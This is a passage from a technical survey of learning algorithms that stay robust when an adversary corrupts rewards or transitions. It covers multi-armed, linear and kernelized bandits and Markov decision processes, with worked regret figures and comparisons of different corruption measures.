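where H is about log₂T. The assumed corruption is therefore large at first and halves from phase to phase later on. An early mistake would affect most of the run, while a late one has less time to do damage.

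With K = 10 arms, a million rounds and C = 50, the allowance is 100 in the early phases, 64 in phase 12 and 32 in phase 13, so phase 13 is the first in which the adversary can make the algorithm eliminate the best arm. That phase has 81,920 rounds, so 50 units of corruption can change the averages only slightly. If the algorithm eliminates the best arm, it keeps another that is within 2CK/81,920, or about 0.012, of it. The algorithm can make the same mistake in later phases, but the possible additional loss per round halves each time. These losses add up to at most about 15,400 over the rest of the run.

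In general, the first unsafe phase leaves an error of order CK divided by its length, and the remaining rounds are at most about C times as long as that phase. The product is KC², and the total regret is of order

√(KT) + KC²,

up to logarithms. With a known budget, the rate is √(KT) + KC. The table gives both for ten arms and a million rounds, without constants or logarithms. It also includes elimination with a fixed guess of √T = 1,000, and the rate √(KT) + C∞ that Exp3.P achieves without knowing the budget of a weak adversary.

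| Corruption | Strong, budget known | Strong, PE-WR | Strong, fixed guess of 1,000 | Weak, budget unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,262 | 4,162 | 13,162 | 3,172 |
| 100 | 4,162 | 103,162 | 13,162 | 3,262 |
| 1,000 | 13,162 | none below T | 13,162 | 4,162 |

Wang and colleagues also state bounds of KC√T and √(KC)·T^(2/3) for a master algorithm that chooses among copies with different assumed budgets. With ten arms and a million rounds, the second bound would improve on PE-WR's once C exceeds about 215, when both bounds are already near 464,000. The master's bounds are less secure because the proof applies a general theorem about such masters and does not address corruption in the rewards the master uses to compare the copies.

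### Guessing √T

The fixed guess does surprisingly well in the table. It costs more than PE-WR when C is below T^(1/4), about 32, and much less between there and √T. He and colleagues recommend this choice for linear contextual bandits, where their algorithm takes an assumed budget Ĉ and has regret of order

d√T + dĈ

as long as the true budget is no larger. Setting Ĉ = √T only doubles this rate compared with Ĉ = 0. The learner is then safe for every C up to √T. Above that it has no guarantee, but the impossibility result rules out a useful one for any algorithm with near-optimal clean regret, apart from constants and logarithms.

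In a bandit with K arms, widening the confidence intervals adds K times the guessed corruption budget to the regret bound, so the added term equals the clean rate at a smaller guess, √(T/K) for T rounds. With ten arms and a million rounds, this guess is 316. It raises the bound to 6,325, twice the clean rate, and protects against corruption up to 316.

A learner that expects more corruption can tolerate more of it by accepting higher regret in clean runs. Jiafan He and colleagues prove that a learner with d features that accepts clean regret R can set its guess of the corruption budget, Ĉ, to R/d and withstand corruption up to that level. They also prove that any algorithm with the same clean regret fails at a budget of that order. With ten features and a million rounds, a guess of 1,000 gives a clean regret rate of 20,000. A guess of 10,000 lets the learner tolerate ten times as much corruption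 but raises the rate to 110,000. The learner accepts this higher rate in every run, attacked or not, so the right guess depends on how likely a large attack is.

Bogunovic and colleagues tested a simplified version of their agnostic algorithm with five features, 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. To make the test hard, they began the attack in the first phase whose allowance was below 150. Two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, faced attacks from the start. Average final regret over ten runs was similar for all three. But in the two worst runs, LinUCB and Thompson sampling had linear regret, while the agnostic algorithm's regret levelled off. On clean data, a version given the true budget of zero had considerably lower regret than the agnostic one, because it could eliminate actions sooner.

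### When the learner cannot avoid informative data

The impossibility proof depends on a learner that stops pulling arm 2 and so stops learning about it. In some contextual problems this cannot happen, because the features of every action vary at random from round to round and any choice gives information about all the unknown weights. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy algorithm in this setting. It fits the weights by least squares and always takes the action that looks best, with no exploration and no knowledge of the budget. Against a strong adversary its regret is of order

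(√(dT) + C log T)/λ₀,

up to logarithms in the first term, where λ₀ measures how much the observed features vary in their least varied direction. The corruption term is linear in C instead of quadratic, but the bound becomes useless as λ₀ approaches zero. In simulations with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 50, the most damaging attack reversed the sign of every mean reward. Without random variation in the features, regret was still rising linearly at the end of the run. With substantial variation, it was nearly flat.

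## Measuring corruption in linear and kernelized bandits

In an ordinary bandit, a false reward changes the average of only one arm. In a linear bandit, each action is represented by a vector a of d known features, and its mean reward is assumed to be ⟨a, θ⟩, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its unknown weight in θ. The learner estimates θ from all its observations, usually by least squares, and can then predict the reward of actions it has never taken. A false reward therefore distorts the prediction for every action that shares features with the one whose reward was corrupted.

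Suppose ads have two features, a picture and a discount. Ad A is (1, 0), ad B is (0, 1), and a mixed ad is (½, ½). The learner has shown A 100 times, B once and the mixed ad never. If the one reward from B is too high by 1, the estimated weight of a discount rises by 1 and the prediction for the mixed ad rises by 0.5. The same error in one of A's 100 rewards raises that prediction by only 0.005. In general, let V be the sum of a_t a_tᵀ over past rounds, where a_t is the feature vector of the action taken in round t. An error of c in a reward from action x then changes the prediction for action b by bᵀV⁻¹x·c, so the harm depends on which actions the learner has taken and how often, as well as on the size of the error.

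### Five measures of one attack

Liu and colleagues sort earlier work on linear bandits by five measures of corruption. Each measure is the number of rounds times a kind of average of the corruption sizes.

| Measure | Definition | Average used |
|---|---|---|
| C | Σ_t \|c_t(a_t)\| | mean, on the chosen action |
| C∞ | Σ_t max_a \|c_t(a)\| | mean, on the most corrupted action |
| C_sq | √(T Σ_t c_t(a_t)²) | root mean square, on the chosen action |
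| C_sq,∞ | √(T Σ_t max_a c_t(a)²) | root mean square, on the most corrupted action |
| C_ms | T·max_{t,a} \|c_t(a)\| | maximum over all rounds and actions |

The last measure, C_ms, comes from work on misspecification, where the true rewards differ from a linear function by up to a fixed amount in every round. Because a mean never exceeds a root mean square, which never exceeds a maximum, C is the smallest of the five measures, C_ms is the largest, and C_sq,∞ is the second largest. C∞ and C_sq both lie between C and C_sq,∞, and either can be the larger.

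Here are three possible attacks on a run of 10,000 rounds. A burst changes the reward of every action by 1 during 100 of the rounds. A steady bias changes the reward of every action by 0.01 in every round. A targeted bias changes the reward of only one action by 0.01 in every round, and the learner takes that action 100 times.

| Attack | C | C∞ | C_sq | C_sq,∞ | C_ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
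| Steady bias | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted bias | 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

C and C∞ each have the same value for the burst as for the steady bias. The other three measures have different values for the two, because squaring or taking a maximum gives more weight to large errors.

The best known regret bounds for linear bandits use three of the measures. Ignoring logarithms, their corruption terms are dC, √d·C_sq and √d·C∞. With d = 25 features, these terms are 2,500, 5,000 and 500 for the burst, 2,500, 500 and 500 for the steady bias, and 25, 50 and 500 for the targeted bias. The first bound is better than the second when errors are rare and large, and the second is better when the error is small and constant. The third improves on both for the burst but is the worst for the targeted bias, because C∞ counts changes the learner never saw.

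### Where d and √d come from

For a fixed set of actions and a known budget, the best possible rates up to logarithms are

d√T + dC and d√T + √d·C∞.

With 25 features, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 1,000, the clean term is 25,000. Corruption adds 25,000 under the first rate and 5,000 under the second. Liu and colleagues attain both rates with one algorithm, randomised phased elimination, which takes as input an allowance Z, set to dC for the first rate or √d·C∞ for the second.

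1. The learner computes a G-optimal design over the surviving actions. This is a probability distribution p for which the matrix G = Σ p(a)·aaᵀ satisfies aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d for every surviving action a, so that no action's reward is especially hard to predict.
2. In each of the m rounds, it draws an action independently from p.
3. It estimates the weights by θ̂ = (mG)⁻¹ Σ a_t r_t, using only the rewards r_t from this epoch.
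4. It discards each action whose predicted reward falls short of the highest by more than 8√(d log(KT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where K is the number of actions.
5. It doubles m and starts again with the remaining actions.

With K = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and the figures above, the first epoch lasts about 633 rounds and the ninth about 162,000. The ninth epoch's threshold allows 0.5 for noise. It also allows 0.06 for corruption if C∞ is at most 1,000, or 0.31 if the learner knows only that C is at most 1,000.

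The two values of Z follow from how rewards enter a prediction. The predicted reward of action b is the average over the epoch of bᵀG⁻¹a_t·r_t, so a reward from action a is multiplied by bᵀG⁻¹a. The design guarantees that these multipliers are at most d in absolute value and that their root mean square under p is at most √d.

A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws an action with a multiplier near d and shift the prediction by as much as dC/m. A weak adversary sets its corruptions before the draw, so the average effect of a round is at most the largest corruption times the average size of the multiplier. This gives a total shift of about √d·C∞/m. If we write either shift as Z/m, with Z equal to dC or √d·C∞, it adds about Z to the regret of the next epoch, which has 2m rounds. There are about log T epochs, so the total corruption term is Z log T.

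If the action set consists of 25 orthogonal vectors in 25 dimensions, the problem is an ordinary 25-armed bandit. The design is uniform, and the multiplier is 25 for b and 0 for every other action. A strong adversary gains a factor of 25 by attacking only b, while a weak adversary gains nothing, because the learner draws b in only one round out of 25.

Now suppose the actions are all combinations of 25 yes-or-no attributes, each coded as +1/5 or −1/5. An action's multiplier is the number of attributes it shares with b minus the number on which they differ, and its average absolute value is about 4. A weak adversary can raise the rewards of actions that resemble b and lower the rest. Nearly every draw then pushes the prediction for b upwards, and each unit of corruption is multiplied by about four on average. The factor √d therefore comes from overlap between the actions' features.

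The lower bound for dC is the one described earlier for orthogonal arms. For √d·C∞, Liu and colleagues use a construction from the misspecification literature, with errors of the same size in every round.

No deterministic algorithm can attain the second rate, because a weak adversary can predict its actions and make C∞ equal to C. Predicting actions does not help the adversary against a bound in C_sq, which already excludes the actions the learner did not take. Liu and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm attains d√T + √d·C_sq.

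The robust phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues has a larger corruption term, d^{3/2}·C. It gives every action in its design at least about 1/d of the epoch, averages the repeated rewards of each action, and fits the weights to those averages. A strong adversary that concentrates on one action can therefore shift its average by dC/m, and the analysis adds another factor of √d in going from these averages to the predictions for other actions.

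### Giving uncertain observations less weight

Elimination needs the same actions to remain available throughout an epoch. In a contextual problem they may change every round, and the standard method is an upper-confidence-bound algorithm called OFUL, or LinUCB. It estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large weights, and keeps the matrix

Σ_t = λI + (the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over past actions x_i).

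The learner's uncertainty about an action x is u(x) = √(xᵀΣ_t⁻¹x), which is large if the learner has little data on x's combination of features. The algorithm takes the action that maximizes the predicted reward plus β·u(x). On clean data a β of order √d is enough, and the uncertainties of the chosen actions add up to about √(dT), so the regret is of order d√T.

The first robust version made β larger. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, proved that this gives regret of order d(C + 1)√T when C is known. Corruption multiplies the clean regret because the larger β adds regret in every round. For 25 features, a million rounds and C = 100, the rate is above 2.5 million, more than the number of rounds.

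The result also holds, with the same regret rate, when the adversary falsifies the features the learner sees but not the rewards. The budget then limits the distance between the true and false feature vectors, summed over all rounds and available actions.

CW-OFUL, the algorithm of *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, makes the corruption term additive by changing the regression. After taking action x_t, with uncertainty u_t at that moment, the learner gives the observation the weight

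w_t = min(1, α/u_t), with α = √d/C

for noise of constant size. The observation enters the ridge regression and the matrix Σ with this weight, and the learner chooses its next action by the same rule as OFUL.

The proof first bounds how far corruption can move the estimate. Measured in the same units as β, a false reward shifts it by at most |c_t|·w_t·u_t, which is at most α|c_t|. Later observations only reduce the uncertainty about x_t, so this bound still holds. The total shift is at most αC = √d, which is the same order as the effect of noise, so β needs to grow by only a constant factor.

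In exchange, the learner discards some information. Rounds with full weight add d√T to the regret, as on clean data. In the other rounds w_t = α/u_t, so u_t = w_t·u_t²/α. The sum of w_t·u_t² is of order d, up to logarithms, whatever actions the learner takes, because each term reduces a limited amount of uncertainty. The values of u_t in these rounds therefore sum to about d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β gives dC. The total is d√T + dC, or 27,500 in the example.

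With d = 25 and C = 100, α is 0.05. If λ = 1 and the learner takes a unit-length action in a direction it has not explored, the first observation gets a weight of 0.05. A reward that is too high by 1 then raises the estimated coefficient in that direction by 0.048, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary regression. The learner needs about 760 observations in that direction before it gives new ones full weight.

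If every worse action is at least Δ below the best one available, the regret improves to order d²/Δ + dC. CW-OFUL is deterministic, so a weak adversary can still force a corruption term of order dC∞. Liu and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √d·C∞ when the actions change from round to round.

Reducing the influence of uncertain observations also works for heavy-tailed noise, as *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* showed in 2026. The noise need only have a finite moment of order 1 + s, for some s between 0 and 1, so its variance may be infinite. The algorithm divides each prediction error by a scale and applies Huber's loss, which limits the effect of any error that is still large. When corruption determines the scale, dividing by it has the same effect, up to logarithms, as CW-OFUL's weights. For noise of bounded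 scale, the regret is of order

d·T^{1/(1+s)} + d·T^{(1−s)/(2(1+s))}·max(1, C).

At s = 1, the bound is d√T + dC, the same as for light-tailed noise. With heavier tails, at s = ½ and a million rounds, the clean term rises from 1,000d to 10,000d, and each unit of corruption adds 10d instead of d. Each update takes a constant amount of computation, while an earlier method for finite-variance noise refits to all past data in every round.

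### Corruption that keeps the rewards linear

Some papers restrict the adversary to corruptions of the form c_t(a) = ⟨a, v_t⟩, where it fixes the vector v_t before the draw. This replaces the weights θ with θ + v_t for one round, so the adversary can no longer change one action's reward independently of the others. In the opening example, it cannot lower the reward of the mixed ad without lowering that of A or B.

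With the 25 yes-or-no attributes, an unrestricted adversary could make each unit of corruption shift the prediction for b by about four units. Under a linear corruption, the prediction for b moves on average by no more than the actual change in b's reward, because the predictions come from a linear model and follow the change in the weights exactly.

Algorithms for adversarial linear bandits, in which the weights may change arbitrarily every round, handle such corruption without modification. Their regret on the observed rewards is of order d√T against any fixed action. Converting to true rewards adds at most 2C∞, as shown earlier, so the total is of order d√T + C∞, without the factor √d. Liu and colleagues cite several other algorithms that adapt to the size of the gaps, with clean regret of order d² log T/Δ, and also tolerate linear corruption.

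The restriction does not limit a strong adversary. Such an adversary changes only the reward of an action it has already seen, and for any nonzero action, some vector v_t produces exactly that change.

In a harder problem that combines both kinds of interference, the true weights θ_t change every round and the adversary also adds an arbitrary corruption to the observed reward. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed action on the true rewards ⟨a, θ_t⟩. Liu and colleagues obtained a regret bound of d√T + √d·C∞ against a weak adversary. Their proof shows how a root-mean-square measure can enter a bound through the analysis alone.

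The algorithm's estimate of the comparison action's reward in round t has a bias of up to ε_t·z_t, where ε_t is the largest corruption in that round and z_t is the learner's uncertainty about the action. An earlier method cancels this bias by adding an exploration bonus with scale factor α in every round. The bonus subtracts αz_t² from the regret bound but adds about αd per round. Since ε_t·z_t − αz_t² is at most ε_t²/(4α), the total is of order Σε_t²/α + αdT. Choosing α to minimize this total gives √(dT Σε_t²), which is √d·C_sq,∞.

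Liu and colleagues instead add a bonus only when the uncertainty in some direction exceeds its previous maximum. The bonuses then contribute about αd over the whole run, up to a logarithmic factor. If z is the largest z_t, the bias totals at most C∞·z, and the bonuses subtract αz². The same calculation gives C∞²/α + αd, and the best α gives √d·C∞. For the burst of 100 corrupted rounds, this change reduces the corruption term tenfold.

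Against a strong adversary, their rate was √(d³T) + dC. In October 2026, Di and Gu reduced it to √(dT log K) + dC for K actions, using the radius-based algorithm described earlier. For a general action set, they apply the algorithm to a fine grid of points and obtain d√T + dC. With 25 features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, this general rate is 50,000, down from 150,000.

The grid makes this last result impractical. Liu and colleagues use a grid for a similar purpose, with at most T^d points, or 10^150 in the example. The logarithm of that number is only d log T, so the grid adds little to the regret bound, but no computer could store the points. Liu and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for general sets, with regret of order d³√T + d^{5/2}·C. With 25 features, the first term is smaller than T only after about 244 million rounds.

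### Kernelized bandits

Kernelized bandits replace the linear function by a smooth function f of unknown shape. An action x is now a point, such as the settings of a machine, and d is the number of coordinates. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two points are, with k(x, x) usually equal to 1. The function class, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, consists of weighted sums of the functions k(x_i, ·) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum with weights w_i is Σ w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j), and the learner assumes that the norm of f is at most B. This limits how much f can vary:

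|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B√(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the squared exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the values at two points 0.1 apart differ by at most about 0.1B. The kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ gives the linear bandit again.

Algorithms for this class treat f as a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They use the observed points and rewards to compute a posterior mean μ(x), which predicts f(x), and a posterior standard deviation σ(x), which measures uncertainty. Because σ(x) depends only on the locations of the observations, false rewards distort the predictions but cannot directly change the uncertainty estimates.

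The maximum information gain plays the part of the dimension. With K_T for the matrix of kernel values between T observed points and λ for the assumed noise variance, it is

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K_T/λ),

where the maximum is over all choices of T points. It measures how much T noisy observations can reveal about f. Up to logarithms it is d for the linear kernel. For the squared exponential kernel it is of order (log T)^d, and for the Matérn kernel it is T^{d/(2ν+d)}, where a larger ν means smoother functions.

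*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) was the first paper to analyse corruption in this setting. Its adversary is weak and has a budget on all actions. In one example, GP-UCB, the counterpart of UCB1, searches for the highest point of a curve with two peaks. The adversary lowers the rewards near the higher peak by a third of the peak's height until it has used 3.5 units of its budget. By then the algorithm avoids that whole region, including points it has never tried, and keeps sampling around the lower peak.

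When the corruption budget C∞ is known, the algorithm can account for it by widening its confidence interval. Corruption can shift μ(x) by at most C∞·σ(x)/√λ, so the algorithm adds C∞/√λ to the multiplier on σ(x). The values of σ at the chosen points sum to about √(γ_T·T), which makes the corruption term in the regret bound C∞√(γ_T·T). As with the enlarged β in linear bandits, the budget multiplies a term that grows with √T.

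An additive bound followed two years later, against a strong adversary with a known budget. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, proved regret of order

√(T·γ_T) + C·γ_T^{3/2}

for a finite set of points. The algorithm returns to the same few points many times and averages their rewards, so that the adversary has to corrupt many observations to change one average. In each epoch it plans a sequence of points by repeatedly choosing the point with the largest σ. It recomputes σ only when the determinant in the definition of γ_T has grown by a constant factor η, and until then the choice stays the same. The logarithm of the determinant cannot exceed 2γ_T, so there are at most about 2γ_T/log η changes of point. For γ_T = 20 and η = 2, an epoch contains about 58 distinct points, however long it is.

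In an epoch of l rounds, the algorithm then plays each of these points in at least a fraction log η/(2γ_T) of the rounds. Averaging reduces the extra factor in the confidence interval from order C to order Cγ_T/√l. At the end of the epoch, σ is at most of order √(γ_T/l), so a prediction can be off by about C·γ_T^{3/2}/l. Over the next epoch of about 2l rounds, this adds C·γ_T^{3/2} to the regret. For the linear kernel, this gives the same d^{3/2}·C term as robust phased elimination.

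This differs from the best possible by a power of log T for the squared exponential kernel and by a power of T for the Matérn kernel. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses ν = 5/2, a million rounds and C = 100.

| Coordinates d | Clean regret | Corruption term, 2020 | Corruption term, 2022 | Lower bound on corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 316,000 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
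| 2 | 7,200 | 720,000 | 37,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 13,300 | above T | 237,000 | 15,200 |

In experiments with 50,000 rounds and corruption budgets of 50 and 100, GP-UCB had linear regret under four of five attacks on an artificial function and two of the five on a simulated robot that pushes an object to a target. Both robust algorithms withstood all the attacks. The 2020 method generally had lower regret than the newer one, although it has a weaker guarantee. Both used narrower confidence intervals than the theory prescribes, so the experiments test the algorithms' design more than the bounds.

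Even C∞ can greatly overestimate the danger. The 2022 paper cites Kirschner and Krause, who study corruptions that do not depend on the action. Such a corruption shifts the rewards of all actions by the same amount in a round, so their order stays the same. They limit only the size of each shift and obtain regret close to the rate without corruption, although C∞ may grow linearly in T.

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) allows errors of any size and limits the number of corrupted rounds instead.

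Two papers from May 2026 let the reward function change every round, as in adversarial linear bandits. *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* (Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) allows any bounded function from the class in each round and obtains regret of order T^{(ν+d)/(2ν+d)} for the Matérn kernel, which matches the best rate for a fixed function. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (2026) obtains nearly optimal regret with a kernelized form of Exp3.

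These results also apply to corruption that keeps the reward function within the class. If an oblivious adversary corrupts rewards this way and there is no other noise, the learner's expected regret on true rewards is at most the clean rate plus 2C∞. With three coordinates and C∞ = 100, the corruption term is 200. The table's figure of 237,000 also covers corruptions that no smooth function could produce.

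### Hiding a peak in a smooth function

A short calculation reproduces the lower bound in the table. Suppose that f is flat except for one peak of height h, and that its smoothness is ν, so the peak must be about h^{1/ν} wide. The peak can then be in any of about h^{−d/ν} places. A strong adversary removes the extra reward whenever the learner samples the peak, which uses h of its budget each time. It can do this C/h times. If the learner searches all the places equally, the adversary can hide the peak for about (C/h)·h^{−d/ν} rounds. Choosing h so that this equals T gives h = (C/T)^{ν/(ν+d)}, and the learner loses h in nearly every round, for a total of

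C^{ν/(ν+d)}·T^{d/(ν+d)}.

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a constant times the distance between two points, which corresponds to ν = 1. With one coordinate, a million rounds and C = 100, the peak is 0.01 high and could be in about 100 places. The adversary can hide the peak for 10,000 samples taken there, which is enough for the whole run if the learner spreads its samples evenly. The regret is then about 10,000, or 100 per unit of corruption. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) covers this class, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, credit it with optimal guarantees against strong adversaries.

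In Zhang and Wang's own problem, a random context with d coordinates arrives each round, and each arm's reward is a smooth function of it, with smoothness β. A margin exponent α describes how rarely two arms are nearly tied, with larger values meaning fewer near-ties. Up to logarithms, the corruption term is

C^{β(1+α)/(β+d)}·T^{(d−αβ)/(β+d)} if αβ is below d, and C otherwise.

At α = 0, this is the rate for the hidden peak. Near-ties matter because a small corruption can reverse the order of two arms only where they are almost equal. For β = 2, α = 1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the corruption term with four coordinates is about 10,000, compared with clean regret of about 1,000. With two coordinates, the corruption term falls to 1,000.

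Zhang and Wang also require that the learner favour one arm over another only if its true expected reward is higher in that context. They show that an attack whose total corruption is constant up to logarithmic factors can make an unprotected learner break this rule in a constant share of rounds without changing the order of the learner's regret. The attack exploits arms that are tied or nearly tied. Choosing the wrong one loses almost no reward, but it still gives one seller or creator exposure that another has earned equally.

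## Measuring corruption of rewards and transitions in Markov decision processes

In a bandit, a false reward in one round does not change the choices available in the next. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the adversary can also alter transitions, which moves the learner to a different state. A measure of corruption therefore has to cover changes to both transition probabilities and rewards, and papers have combined the two in several incompatible ways.

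### What a false transition changes

Suppose the news site from the first section has a better article, which leaves a reader engaged with probability 0.9 and bored with probability 0.1. In the second step, the best action still earns 0.9 on average from an engaged reader and 0.1 from a bored one, so showing the article is worth 0.82.

If an adversary falsifies the reward of the first step, the site records a wrong number and the visit continues as usual. If it instead turns an engaged reader into a bored one, the reader really is bored, and the site earns 0.8 less on average. The next reward is accurate information about bored readers. Only the record of the article's effect on the reader is misleading, but the site has lost an observation of an engaged reader. An adversary can use this to keep the learner from gathering data. If a state can be reached only through one transition, which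 has probability 0.1, blocking that transition in every episode leaves the learner with no observations from the state.

A false transition can also distort estimates more than a false reward. Suppose each episode has ten steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the learner has taken an action 100 times at the first step. One false reward shifts the action's estimated value by at most 0.01. One false transition that replaces a next state of value 9 with one of value 0 shifts it by 0.09.

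Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, use occupancy measures to describe the difficulty of changing transitions. A policy's occupancy measure gives the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step, and the policy's value is the sum of these probabilities multiplied by the rewards. If the transitions are fixed, the occupancy measure stays the same however much an adversary changes the rewards, and many algorithms for adversarial rewards rely on this. If the transitions change, the same policy has different occupancy measures in different episodes. For example, a policy that always shows the article meets an engaged reader in 90 per cent of normal visits, but in only 80 per cent of visits where the adversary has lowered this probability.

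Some adversaries falsify only the learner's observation of the state. Zhang's (2021) lecture slides, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and Applications to Block MDP*, give the example of a robot player that receives altered images while the game itself is unchanged. The learner picks an action that suits the false state, and the environment applies it to the real one. On the news site, the reader would still be engaged, but the site would choose its second action as if the reader were bored. Regret in this model is based on the rewards the learner's actions earn in the real states.

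### Five ways to add up the changes

For a given episode, step, state and action, let ρ be the absolute change in the mean reward, and let δ be the total variation between the normal and corrupted transition probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0.2, δ is 0.1. For an adversary that replaces outcomes after seeing them, total variation is the smallest probability of replacement that can turn one distribution into the other. Here the adversary has to replace one engaged reader in nine, an average of 0.1 replacements per visit.

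**Corrupted episodes.** For episodic reinforcement learning, Lykouris and colleagues let C be the number of episodes in which anything differs from the normal process. In such an episode, the adversary may replace every reward and transition, as well as the distribution of the initial state. A tiny change to one probability adds as much to C as a complete replacement. Wei and colleagues let the environment pick any initial state in every episode without counting this as corruption.

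**Separate sums for rewards and transitions.** *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* criticises the count of episodes for ignoring the size of the changes. It uses two budgets,

C_r = Σ_t Σ_h max ρ and C_p = Σ_t Σ_h max 2δ,

where each maximum is over the states and actions possible at step h of episode t. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, use the same kind of sum for transitions, but they do not need to designate one process as normal. They compare every episode with whichever fixed transition function makes the sum smallest. If the adversary lowers 0.9 to 0.8 in 70 of 100 episodes, the sum is 14 relative to the original probabilities and 6 relative to the altered ones, so C_p is 6. This choice fits their regret, which compares policies in the corrupted episodes themselves.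 They also show that an episode's contribution to C_p bounds the change in a fixed policy's chance of visiting any state.

Their budget for losses, C_L, is instead a slack term in an inequality, like the constant B in Zimmert and Seldin's condition for bandits, so it does not require adding up the changes to individual losses.

**The largest change in the Bellman update.** Wei and colleagues measure how far corruption can move the Bellman update, the mean reward plus the average value of the next state, for any assignment V of values between 0 and 1 to the next states. The worst V gives 1 to the states whose probability rises and 0 to the others, or the reverse, and this moves the average by δ. The reward moves the result by a further ρ, so the largest change is ρ + δ. An episode's corruption is

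c_t = H · max (ρ + δ),

with the maximum over all states and actions, and C is the sum over episodes. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1/H, so no episode pays more than 1. The factor H allows for a change of this size at every step, which ensures that no policy's value changes by more than c_t. Because the formula takes a single maximum, corrupting a second state adds nothing unless the change there is larger.

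**Changes at visited pairs.** *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) also measures the change in the Bellman update, but only at the state and action that occur. The changes at any one step, summed over all episodes, must not exceed a limit ζ. This corresponds to the budget on chosen actions in a bandit. The limit applies in this form when regret compares policies in the normal process, but it has to hold for every possible sequence of states and actions when regret compares them in the corrupted process.

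**The probability ratio.** Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, study learners that estimate the transition probabilities themselves instead of estimating only values. They assume known rewards. At each visited state and action, the corruption is

max |p_t(x′) / p(x′) − 1|,

where p and p_t are the normal and the corrupted probabilities and the maximum is over next states x′ that are possible under p. As in the 2022 paper, the budget applies to each step separately.

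The ratio suits the estimation method, maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. If the ratio measure is c, corruption changes the probability of each outcome by at most c times its normal probability. Corruption then changes the expected log-likelihood by at most c times an average under the true model, which the learner can control by giving uncertain observations less weight.

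### One altered transition

The measures give different values for the same small attack. In one visit of two steps, the adversary changes the article's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 and changes nothing else. The last column of the table gives the values for a change from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 instead.

| Measure | 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 become 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
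| Corrupted episodes | 1 | 1 |
| C_p, the sum of absolute changes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest change in the Bellman update, times H = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in the Bellman update, if the site shows the article | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability ratio, if the site shows the article | 1 | not allowed |

In the first case, the measures range from 0.1 to 1. If the site shows the quiz instead, the two measures based on visited pairs are 0, while the first three are unchanged. The true loss in value is 0.08, since the article's value falls from 0.82 to 0.74. This loss is smaller than any of the non-zero measures because the values of the two next states differ by 0.8 rather than 1.

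The second and third rows agree only because H = 2. C_p contains a factor of two because it adds the rise and the fall in probability, while the Bellman measure contains a factor of H. In a 50-step episode, the same change at a single step would still give a C_p of 0.2 but a Bellman measure of 5.

The ratio change is 1 because the chance of a bored reader doubles. The fall from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a ratio change of 0.11. Rare outcomes dominate this measure, as the next table shows for an adversary that always shifts 0.1 of probability.

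| Normal chance of a bored reader | Corrupted chance | Total variation | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | not allowed |

The ratio is always at least twice the total variation, and it has no upper limit. A budget stated in ratios therefore restricts the adversary most on outcomes that are unlikely under the normal process.

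The 2024 paper of Ye and colleagues requires the normal and corrupted probabilities to allow the same next states. Without this condition, the definition would miss the new outcome in the last row, since it compares probabilities only for states that were already possible. Maximum likelihood would also fail, because a single transition that has zero probability under the true model reduces that model's likelihood to zero. The learner then rejects the true model in favour of any model that allows the transition. The condition is reasonable for noisy systems in which every outcome has some chance, but it excludes an attacker who can send the learner anywhere, such as the hostile chatbot user in the model of Zhang and colleagues.

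### Attacks that never stop at one step

A budget that adds up changes over the whole run describes a permanent weak point poorly. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. If an adversary fully controls the transition at that router, C_p can grow by 2 in every episode, reaching two million after a million episodes. A regret bound proportional to C_p is then useless.

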